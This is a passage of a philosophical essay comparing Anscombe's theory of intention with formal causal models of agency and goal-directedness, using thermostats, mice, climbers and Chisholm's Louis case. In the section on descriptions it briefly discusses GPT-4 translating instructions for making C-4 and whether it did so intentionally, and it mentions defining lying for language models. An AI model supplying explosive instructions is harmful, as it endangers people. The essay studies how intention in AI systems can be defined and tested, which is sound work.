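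Compagno and Zennaro accept that separating earlier from later variables removes the cycle. They object that such models need measurements at several times, whereas a structural final model needs only one set of observations. A structural final model also fits people who act in advance. Someone who turns on the heater before a cold night isn't responding to an earlier cold room, because the room hasn't been cold yet.

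However, this person responds to a temperature that never occurs, because the heater prevents it. A temperature that never occurs can't affect anyone, but an expectation of it can. Compagno and Zennaro say as much when they explain that agents infer what would happen if they did nothing. They can leave the expectation out of the model only because they assume that the agent's causal knowledge is perfect, so the expected temperature is always the one that would have occurred.

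The assumption excludes people whose beliefs are false. Compagno mentions someone who performs magical rites to stay healthy, and says this intention would leave no observable trace, since the rites have no effect on health. A structural final model can't represent this person, because it requires the aim to be a real effect of the action. But the intention could still leave a trace in the rites, which might stop once the person felt safe from illness. A causal model can represent that with a variable for what the person believes.

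A structural final model, as Compagno and Zennaro define it, is also a structural causal model, with twice as many variables. Its arrow from T to H⋆ works mathematically like any other arrow, and they test for it with ordinary interventions. They can interpret the arrow as a relation between an action and its end, but a causalist can equally read T as the temperature the agent expects, and the arrow as the influence of that expectation. Moreover, the arrow starts from the cold room the agent wants to avoid. The end is the warm room, T⋆, and no arrow leads from T⋆ to the heater.

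## What separates an agent from a thermostat?

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room gets cold and off when it is warm enough. A person sitting beside the heater might do exactly the same. Compagno and Zennaro's method of detecting agents would give the same result for both, yet hardly anyone would say the thermostat warms the room intentionally.

### Purpose as feedback

One response is that the thermostat does have a purpose, and that purposes are less mysterious than philosophers think. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, took this view in an essay that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They classified behaviour purely by what an observer can see from outside:

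- Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal keeps correcting what the thing does.

A torpedo that seeks its target is both purposeful and teleological in this sense, and so is a thermostat. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct. A clock isn't purposeful, even though somebody made it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final state.

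This definition doesn't require the future to cause the present, because the thermostat responds to the current temperature. It also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movements. A machine that overcorrects swings further and further past its target, and patients with a damaged cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

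The words "may interpret" make purpose depend on someone's interpretation, but the essay also describes the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact, which holds however anyone interprets it. If interpretation is enough to make behavior purposeful, very little is excluded. According to Nahas's *Organisms as Agents* (2025), Rosenblueth and Wiener later counted the movements of a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

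The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that a goal needn't be anything in the surroundings. For example, King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist and so can't send them any signals. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that if a car is chasing a man down a road, it makes no difference to our analysis whether a driver or a mechanism is steering.

Taylor's objection defeats the 1943 definition, but a defender of feedback can repair the definition by putting the goal inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can control a heater in a room that has never been that warm. It is harder to say what the thermostat's goal is. If we put a hot lamp next to it, it will leave the heater off while the room freezes. Strictly, it regulates the temperature of its own sensor, and it regulates the room only because someone has hung it in a sensible place.

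Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made a similar point using the example of a ship. When a pilot steers, we attribute the purpose to the pilot, not to pilot and ship as a single whole. If a mechanism replaces the pilot, the purpose belongs to the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and hull under the cybernetic definition. If the pilot is only following orders, we have to ask the commander where the ship is going and why. As Nahas explains the argument, a description of the feedback covers how the ship stays on course but leaves out the further end that the course serves. Similarly, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because a householder set it to 20.

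### Explanations that only sound purposive

Von Wright's distinctions help to explain why people nevertheless say that the thermostat came on "in order to" warm the room. Von Wright separates how an explanation is worded from what makes it true, which gives four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The mercury rose because the water was hot | A lawlike connection |
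| Teleological | He ran in order to catch the train | What he intended and believed |
| Quasi-teleological | She is breathing faster in order to keep her blood chemistry in balance | A lawlike connection |
| Quasi-causal | War broke out in 1914 because of the shots at Sarajevo | What the politicians intended and believed |

The word after "quasi" describes how the explanation sounds, so a quasi-teleological explanation sounds purposive but is causal.

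The thermostat belongs in the third row. A person can turn on a heater in order to warm the room even if, unknown to her, it is broken. Explaining the thermostat's behaviour, however, relies on actual connections between the cold, the switch and the heater. If the heater is broken, we may still say that the thermostat clicked on to warm the room, but then we are describing what the thermostat is for, and that purpose comes from the person who installed it.

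This is a good account of the two explanations, but it doesn't establish which things can have purposes of their own. Even when the heater is broken, the explanation of the person's action still holds because she believes the heater works. If the thermostat had beliefs, the explanation of its behavior could still hold too. So we still need a reason to deny that it has any.

### The cat and the bird

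Anscombe's test is whether her question "Why?" applies. We can ask why the thermostat switched on, but the answer is either a cause or the householder's reason. The thermostat has no reason of its own to give, and it couldn't refuse the question by saying it hadn't noticed what it was doing.

The ability to answer can't be essential, though, because Anscombe says in §2 of *Intention* that animals can have intentions but can't express them. She thinks a cat's movements as it stalks a bird no more express an intention than a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop.

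We can still say that the cat is crouching because it is stalking the bird, and this description has the same form as those of the man at the pump. Anscombe adds in §47 that the form isn't enough by itself, because any event with effects can be described more widely in this way. A thermostat that closes a circuit is also warming the room and adding to the gas bill. But the cat also perceives the bird, and it does something characteristic if it catches the bird.

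Perception is also part of Anscombe's account of wanting. She writes in §36 that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get," but she restricts this to creatures with sensation, which can be said to know the thing they are after. A plant that leans towards the light isn't trying to get it in this sense. She thinks we can ascribe such knowledge to a creature only if we also ascribe wants to it, and vice versa.

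An engineer might object that the thermostat also perceives, because it has a sensor. Anscombe could reply that the cat shows its knowledge of the bird in many ways. It watches the bird, waits while the bird is on a high branch, follows it round a bush and gives up when it flies off, whereas the thermostat does one thing at one temperature. This explains why we treat the two differently, but a more complicated machine could do all of these things. Anscombe would presumably want to know whether that machine had sensation, but *Intention* doesn't say how to find out.

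### Would it change its ways?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. This test does not mention sensation. A rock can block a pipe as well as a plug made for the job, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit meets the definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers reacted differently to them.

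To express this in a causal model, they give each ordinary variable a second one, called a mechanism variable, which represents *how* the first depends on its direct causes. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

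0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. It should therefore choose right. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the probable place of the cheese. Suppose we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. Its decision rule thus depends on where the cheese tends to be, and for similar reasons on how slippery the ice is. Writing a tilde for mechanism variables:

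X̃ → D̃ ← Ũ

These arrows point the opposite way from those in the first graph. Compagno tried to draw the same thing in 2023 by reversing the arrow between the heater and the temperature. Here nothing runs backwards in time, because the mouse learns from earlier trials how its choices turn out. The ordinary graph is also unchanged, so the model can represent both what the choice causes and what it is for.

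Two more tests separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting to the cheese as well. The second test is close to Anscombe's point that nobody can do P in order that Q while accepting that P makes no difference to Q.

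All this requires the agent to know about the change. An experimenter who moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, will learn nothing about the mouse's goal. Compagno's ban on medals had the same limitation.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. A person would notice and stop using the heater, but the thermostat would keep switching it on, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent. Compagno and Zennaro's simulated heater agent is not one either, because its rule is just as fixed.

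But if the designers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They treat programs that learn by trial and error the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program generally doesn't count as one because it no longer changes.

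This seems right about where the thermostat's purpose comes from, and it agrees with Jonas. Calling the combination an agent is less satisfying, since the designers do all the adapting. The definition is also broader than it may seem. An engineer could easily build a thermostat that checks whether the room warms up after it turns the heater on, and reverses its rule if the room cools instead. This device would pass the test that an ordinary thermostat fails. Kenton and colleagues can accept this, because they are defining agency in a modest sense and not intentional action. But if we doubt that an ordinary thermostat acts intentionally, adding this check is unlikely to change our minds. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention would also let in the modified thermostat.

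### How goal-directed is it?

Other researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a decision is directed towards a given utility to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it maximises that utility. If the utility is getting cheese, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always makes the uniquely best move scores highest.

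Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability. They compare how well an agent performs with how well it could have performed if it had fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance, and 1 means that it did as well as it could. A program that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's behaviour in altered environments and with several goals, and also examines its internal representations.

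These measures are useful for comparing agents that we have already given a task, but they don't distinguish agents from thermostats. A thermostat keeps its sensor as close to 20 degrees as it can, so it would get an excellent score, higher than that of a person who sometimes forgets about the heater.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical objections is that if a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, every route is optimal, so random wandering looks like the pursuit of black holes. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that nothing can be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect.

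A deeper objection is that we can describe the goal more or less finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal would lead it along the same path through the maze. The path also doesn't show whether the mouse would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Anscombe would say that the mouse's movements are intentional under some of these descriptions and not others, but the mouse can't tell us which. We can rule out some descriptions by experiment, for instance by offering bread, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested.

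Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the same goal can take so many internal forms that there is nothing for such a probe to find. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one kind of network and two kinds of probe. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all.

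### Does the description pay its way?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett does not look for a special ingredient that makes something an agent. He says we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by working out what it ought to do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He calls the third method the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it really has them.

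This doesn't make everything an agent. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, but this predicts nothing we didn't know. Describing a thermostat this way helps us predict a little more, and Dennett is willing to credit it with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But he notes that the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are so loosely tied to rooms and warmth that it hardly matters what we say they are about. If we gave it eyes, several ways of heating the house and a need to order its own fuel, fewer and fewer interpretations would fit. Dennett thinks real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point along the way.

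Rajcic and Søgaard take the intentional stance to imply that several equally good interpretations can coexist, which would rule out objective measurement. But Dennett thought that belief was "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one we can discern only by adopting the stance. The person who gives a description does not decide how well it predicts.

His view explains why the difference between cats and thermostats looks like one of degree. It fits less well with Davidson's example of a man at the gym. We may predict the man's behaviour equally well for years whether we describe him as exercising for his health or to see his friends, but we would still suppose that one of these descriptions is wrong.

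### Something to lose

Other philosophers think thermostats and cats differ in kind, because cats have to keep themselves alive. Jonas held that an organism's most basic goal is to keep existing. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an animal that stops breathing and eating soon ceases to exist. Nahas adds that the purposes of artefacts depend on those of agents. A thermostat has a function only because somebody wants a warm room, so we can't use thermostats to explain what it is to want something.

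Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop this approach for behaviour. They describe someone at a party who wants a ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest finds no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, tries a shop and then a café, and finally finds the glass by the sink. Each step is a means to a goal, which is a means to a further goal, such as feeling at home among friends. The structure resembles Anscombe's series from moving an arm to poisoning a household, except that it branches wherever there is more than one way to reach a goal.

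Barandiaran and Rama count behaviour as teleological only if it starts in relation to a goal, the agent can correct it or switch to another method along the way, and it ends in the right manner. An agent that succeeds should move on to something that makes sense given its other goals, and one that fails should either try again in a way that takes the failure into account or turn to something else. A thermostat makes corrections, but it has no other method to try, and failure has no consequences for it. If the heater breaks, the thermostat will hold the switch closed indefinitely.

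These standards come from the agent's need to maintain itself. One objection is that people go on hunger strike. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that a person maintains a network of habits and an identity as well as a body, and that a hunger striker may starve to be a certain kind of person. This is plausible, but it makes "self-maintenance" so broad that it is hard to think of an action that wouldn't serve it.

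The approach also explains something more general than intention. Bacteria maintain themselves, and perhaps they have purposes in Jonas's sense, but it doesn't follow that Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to what they do.

### What could decide between these views?

Experiments can test some of the disagreements. Reversing the heater, so that it cools the room, distinguishes the cybernetic account from the one in *Discovering Agents*. It also gives Dennett a reason to prefer the wiring diagram to the intentional stance for an ordinary thermostat. Someone who assumes that the thermostat wants the room to be warm would predict that it will stop using a heater that cools, but the wiring diagram correctly predicts that it won't.

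Failures are often more informative than successes. In a well-known experiment that Barandiaran and Rama discuss, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, where a baby of eight to twelve months finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby often reaches for A again. We can't tell from the reach alone whether the baby is looking for the toy or repeating a movement, but what the baby does next is better evidence. A baby who finds nothing at A and turns to B was probably after the toy, while one who keeps patting A may not have been.

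The learning thermostat is a harder case, because it is an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents* but not for Jonas, although they agree about everything it does. We could connect it to a power supply that fails whenever the room gets too cold, so that it had to keep the room warm to keep running. If it then behaved just as before, Dennett would say that its new dependence on warmth made no difference to what it wanted. Jonas's followers could reply that, unlike a cat, it still doesn't build or repair itself. Their case would be stronger if they could show that self-maintenance helps to predict behaviour, such as which goals an animal gives up first when it can't pursue them all. Without such evidence, the dispute is about which systems should be called purposive, and further observation of the thermostat won't settle it.

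## What in Anscombe's account do the formal models leave out?

A model can correctly identify what someone is aiming at and still leave out much of what Anscombe thinks makes an action intentional. A better model could fix some of these omissions, but others come from the nature of causal models.

### One man, two descriptions

Louis drives to his uncle's house, planning to kill him. On the way, the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit the example to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1966. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did kill him, but not intentionally.

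This is awkward for a causal model because only one man dies. "The pedestrian died" and "Louis's uncle died" describe the same death, so a variable can't have different values for the two. Ward and colleagues reply that a structural causal influence model can represent either the world or an agent's beliefs about it. Louis believes that the pedestrian and his uncle are different men, so a model of his beliefs can have a variable for each death. Only his uncle's death matters to his utility, and as far as he knows, hitting the pedestrian won't cause it. No path leads from his action through either death to his utility, so he intends neither death.

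Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result without a second variable. Louis thinks the pedestrian is extremely unlikely to be his uncle, so not hitting him has a higher expected utility. By their test, Louis doesn't run the man over intentionally at all.

Compagno points out that giving a variable a value is already a way of describing the world, closer to what philosophers call a fact than to what they call an event. In the case of the man at the pump, variables work well in place of Anscombe's descriptions. The handle moves, the cistern fills and the people in the house die, and each of these can have its own variable. The model then has one decision and a chain of effects where Anscombe has one action with several descriptions. Little is lost, because she also gets from one description to the next through what the pumping brings about.

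The test works less well when the agent knows that two descriptions fit the same thing. Suppose the man sawing the plank learns that it is Smith's and carries on because he needs a shelf. To test whether he intends to cut Smith's plank, we would guarantee that it gets cut and see whether he still saws. He would stop, but only because Smith's plank is also the one he needs for his shelf, so guaranteeing one cut guarantees the other.

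A modeller can get round this by adding a variable for the plank's owner. The man would still have sawn the plank if it had belonged to Jones, but someone with a grudge against Smith would not have. But the mathematics gives no reason to include the owner and leave out the kind of wood. We include the owner because we know people sometimes damage things out of spite, which is the sort of answer they might give to "Why?"

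Other descriptions of an action don't mention its effects. Campbell's example is a Bob Dylan impression. Doing one may require singing certain words in a certain voice, but the impression isn't a further event that the singing causes. Somebody with a heavy cold might make exactly the same sounds without imitating anyone. A modeller could write an equation that sets "impression" to 1 when the singer makes these sounds and means to imitate Dylan. The equation would always give the right value, but it wouldn't describe a cause and its effect, because nobody could set the impression to 0 while leaving the sounds and the singer's understanding as they were. Adding more causal variables can't close this gap, even in principle, because the singing is itself the impression.

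A model of an agent's beliefs is also useful only if we know what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues compare Louis with GPT-4, which translated instructions for making C-4. We know what Louis believes from Chisholm's story, but we have no similar account of GPT-4's beliefs. If GPT-4 didn't recognise the instructions until the user named the explosive, it taught the user to make C-4 unintentionally. If the word "C-4" only made it more cautious, the teaching may have been intentional. Both explanations predict the same change in behaviour when the user names C-4, so the test can't distinguish between them. It would have helped to ask GPT-4, in a separate conversation, what the instructions were for.

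### Who decides that it was an action?

A model of Louis's beliefs deals with his ignorance, but he also lost control of the car. Suppose he recognises his uncle at a crossing. He still means to kill him later, at the house, but seeing him upsets Louis so much that his hands jerk on the wheel and the car hits his uncle. Louis now has no relevant false beliefs, and his uncle's death is what he wanted. If we model the jerk as his decision, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that he intentionally killed his uncle. This is a deviant causal chain, like the one that loosens the grip of Davidson's climber.

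One can reply, correctly, that the jerk wasn't a decision, but the modeller has to settle that before applying the definition. Ward and colleagues draw chance variables as circles and decisions as squares. The shape the modeller chooses for the movement of the wheel therefore determines whether Louis is classed as a murderer or as the victim of an accident.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise assume a special "action variable", whose values are the actions the agent can choose among. They require it to have at least two possible values, which excludes an epileptic's seizure as well as the climber's slip. But if someone acts with a gun to his head, they say the requirement is met only if the modeller counts sacrificing his life as an option.

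Compagno labels one variable as the action before he studies its intended effects, and he calls this choice "arbitrary" in his 2023 paper. Compagno and Zennaro try to detect agents from data, but their method for discovering an agent's aim assumes that the agent has intervened intentionally.

Perhaps a model could give a reason for labelling a variable a decision. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents suggests doing so if the variable would adapt to changes in the effects of the available choices. But the nervous climber's grip also adapts in this way, though he doesn't loosen it intentionally. If his companion were standing safely on a ledge, letting go would bring the climber no relief, so the thought of it wouldn't unnerve him and he would keep hold of the rope.

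A stricter test is based on which movement the climber makes. Suppose the rope runs through a device that releases it when he squeezes. A climber who decides to get rid of his companion will squeeze, while the nervous climber's fingers will still fall open. A causal model can represent this difference. But the test is a version of the proposal that a movement must be sensitive to what the agent intends, and the climber's movements would also pass it if the neurologist read his intentions and moved his fingers to match.

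The formal models are therefore no worse off than other causal theories of action. Whether this gap can be closed even in principle depends on whether anyone can say, in causal terms, how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to count as an intentional action. Davidson despaired of doing so, and Anscombe thought it was the wrong thing to look for.

Compagno's 2024 essay treats deviant cases as outliers in which we can't make sense of what the agent does, and sets them aside. He adds that a model trained on extreme outliers often predicts future behaviour worse than one trained on ordinary cases. That is a good statistical reason to exclude them, but we do understand what happened to the climber. A court trying him for murder would have to decide whether he let go intentionally, regardless of what climbers usually do.

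### Crossing the road

If a lorry hits a woman halfway across a road, it was still true just before that she was crossing it. Michael Thompson and Douglas Lavin each base a theory of action on this point, which Thompson also used to answer Davidson's example of the carbon copies.

Thompson's "Naive Action Theory" starts from explanations such as "I'm walking to the white line because I'm crossing the road". Thompson thinks this explanation, which mentions the larger action, is more basic than "because I want to get to the other side", though many philosophers would take the first as short for the second. On his view, someone who wants or intends to cross already stands in a similar relation to the crossing, though less of it may be under way.

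He supports this with an argument about the parts of an action. To cross the road, the woman has to reach the white line, and she walks to the line because she is crossing the road. To reach the line, she has to get halfway to it, and she walks that far because she is walking to the line. The same reasoning applies to any shorter stretch, so we never arrive at a first piece of the action that only a separate mental state could explain.

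One might object that she has no thoughts about individual stretches of ten centimetres. Thompson can reply that she doesn't need any, as long as she would answer "I'm crossing the road" if someone asked about them. The reply is less convincing for stretches so short that she couldn't notice them. A causalist can also say that one intention to cross causes and guides all the parts.

In "Action as a Form of Temporal Unity", Lavin treats an action as a process whose phases belong together because the agent understands them as steps towards finishing it. He rejects the idea that an action is an event with a special kind of mental cause. The woman's steps are phases of one crossing because she takes each one in order to get across. If she wandered across the road in a daze, her steps might follow the same line, but she wouldn't be taking them for that purpose.

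The variables in the formal models, by contrast, take completed values. The heater is on or off, and Louis's uncle is dead or alive. This causes trouble for attempts that fail. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient with a brain tumour. The patient has a low chance of surviving with surgery and none without it, and dies. They correctly say that the robot intended to save the patient. But their formal definition ascribes an intention to cause the outcome that occurs in a particular setting. In this setting the patient dies with or without surgery, so the definition ascribes no intention about the patient's survival.

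We could easily close this gap by saying that an agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if it would intentionally cause that outcome in at least one setting it considers possible. The robot then intends to save the patient even when it fails, which is what Ward and colleagues want, since they agree with Ashton that intent shouldn't depend on success.

Representing an action in progress is harder. A separate variable for the woman's position at each second would not be enough, because a second woman might step into the road only to fetch her hat, which the wind has dropped on the white line. For the first few seconds the two women's positions would be the same, although only the first woman is crossing the road.

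A policy can distinguish the two women, because when they reach the line, the first woman's policy is to keep going and the second's is to turn back. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that agents could follow a strategy that determines a sequence of actions, and that this would make no difference to their framework. Such a strategy is much like Thompson's larger action, because it explains each step by its place in the whole. But a policy contains an instruction for every situation from the start, whereas a novelist can be writing a novel with no idea how the last chapter will go.

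Alternatively, we could define "She is crossing the road" as "She will reach the other side if nothing interferes". Suppose a gust then blows the second woman's hat onto the far pavement, and she follows it there. She wasn't crossing the road when she first stepped off the kerb, but the definition implies that she was unless we count the gust as interference. We count it as interference because we already know that she was fetching her hat from the white line. So a model can represent the course of an action in any detail we like, but we have to know which action it is before we can say what would interrupt it.

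Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent acts faster than its surroundings change. This is reasonable for flicking a switch, but not for crossing a road, since the traffic changes while the agent is crossing. They accept that such cases need a model with several time steps and new values of the noise terms at each step.

### Never asking the agent

Ward and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their behavioural definition doesn't require examining an agent's beliefs. Compagno similarly says that we can test hypotheses about intentions without asking agents what they think they are doing. Anscombe's account, by contrast, begins with a question to the agent, and the agent's practical knowledge is part of what makes the action intentional.

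The two approaches can classify the same behaviour differently. A man who reads by the fire every evening might gradually edge his chair towards it without noticing. If we heat the room, he stops edging forward, so by the behavioural definition he intends to get warm. But if we ask why he is moving his chair, he will say, "I didn't know I was." Anscombe would conclude that he isn't moving it intentionally.

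A modeller could deal with this case within a causal model by collecting more data. Researchers can ask people what they are doing, record the answers and add a variable for whether the agent is aware of the movement. They could also tell the man that he is moving his chair and see whether he carries on. If he does, he is now moving it intentionally.

An extra variable wouldn't satisfy Anscombe, however, if practical knowledge is a formal cause, as Campbell and others think. When Hugh Grant blinks for a film, the blink has a point that depends on his own recognition of it. An ordinary blink has no such point, even if his eyelids move in exactly the same way. Campbell notes that David Velleman treats the agent's recognition as an efficient cause, which a causal model could represent with an arrow from the recognition to the movement. On Campbell's reading of Anscombe, that arrow would be as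 mistaken as one from the singing to the Dylan impression.

Without the agent's answers, it is also easy to overlook actions that have no aim. Compagno's 2023 paper assumes that every action has some intended effect, and in 2024 he calls the claim that there is no action without intention the "principle of Anscombe". The name is misleading if the principle means that every action aims at a further effect, because Anscombe allows that people can doodle intentionally for no particular reason. Campbell also points out that, for her, not every reason for acting mentions an aim. For example, someone who kills out of revenge may answer, when asked why, that the victim killed their brother.

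The 2026 model can accommodate doodling better than this assumption suggests. Its intentional interventions include an ordinary do() as the extreme case in which the agent has no goal. Compagno and Zennaro also count a variable among its own descendants, so an agent's goal can be the same variable the agent sets. We could therefore model the doodler as having no goal, or as drawing spirals for the sake of drawing spirals. The first option doesn't distinguish doodling from an arbitrary setting of the variable, and the second gives the doodler an aim she may deny having.

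Revenge is harder to capture, because the goal in their model has to be the variable the agent sets or one of its effects, and the brother's death is neither. A modeller can correctly say that the avenger's goal is the killer's death, but the model then leaves out why the avenger wants it.

### What a model is for

The modeller can reply that these omissions don't matter for many purposes. We can find out whether athletes train for medals without a full account of intention. A model can leave out most of what Anscombe says about action and still correctly predict what people will do when their circumstances change.

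Compagno defends his models in this spirit, saying that they belong to Dennett's intentional stance. He also points out that causes are no more directly observable than intentions, and that researchers have to make assumptions to study either. One can accept this defence without accepting his further claim that there are no "real" causes or ends and that only data and models matter.

Ward and colleagues have a different motive. They note that researchers often write that an AI system behaves "as if" it were pursuing something, without explaining what that means. They also cite a definition of lying for language models that leaves out the intention to deceive, because nobody had clearly defined intention for such systems. A testable definition of intention is more useful to them than a word that everyone avoids, even if the definition sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the C-4 case, for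 example, the definition's doubtful result led them to ask what GPT-4 had recognised and what it was trying to do.

The reply is strongest for questions about groups of people. Compagno and Zennaro suggest investigating which effects of a medical treatment discourage patients from continuing it, and why people prefer cars to public transport. A doctor who wants more patients to finish their treatment only needs to know that they stay when the nausea goes away. It matters little whether each patient who drops out could have given nausea as the reason, or whether one of them forgot an appointment.

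The reply is weaker when a definition of intention is supposed to help us judge individuals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want theirs to contribute to judgements of moral responsibility. But if Louis recognises his uncle and his hands jerk on the wheel, a jury has to decide whether he steered into him or lost control before it can apply their definition.
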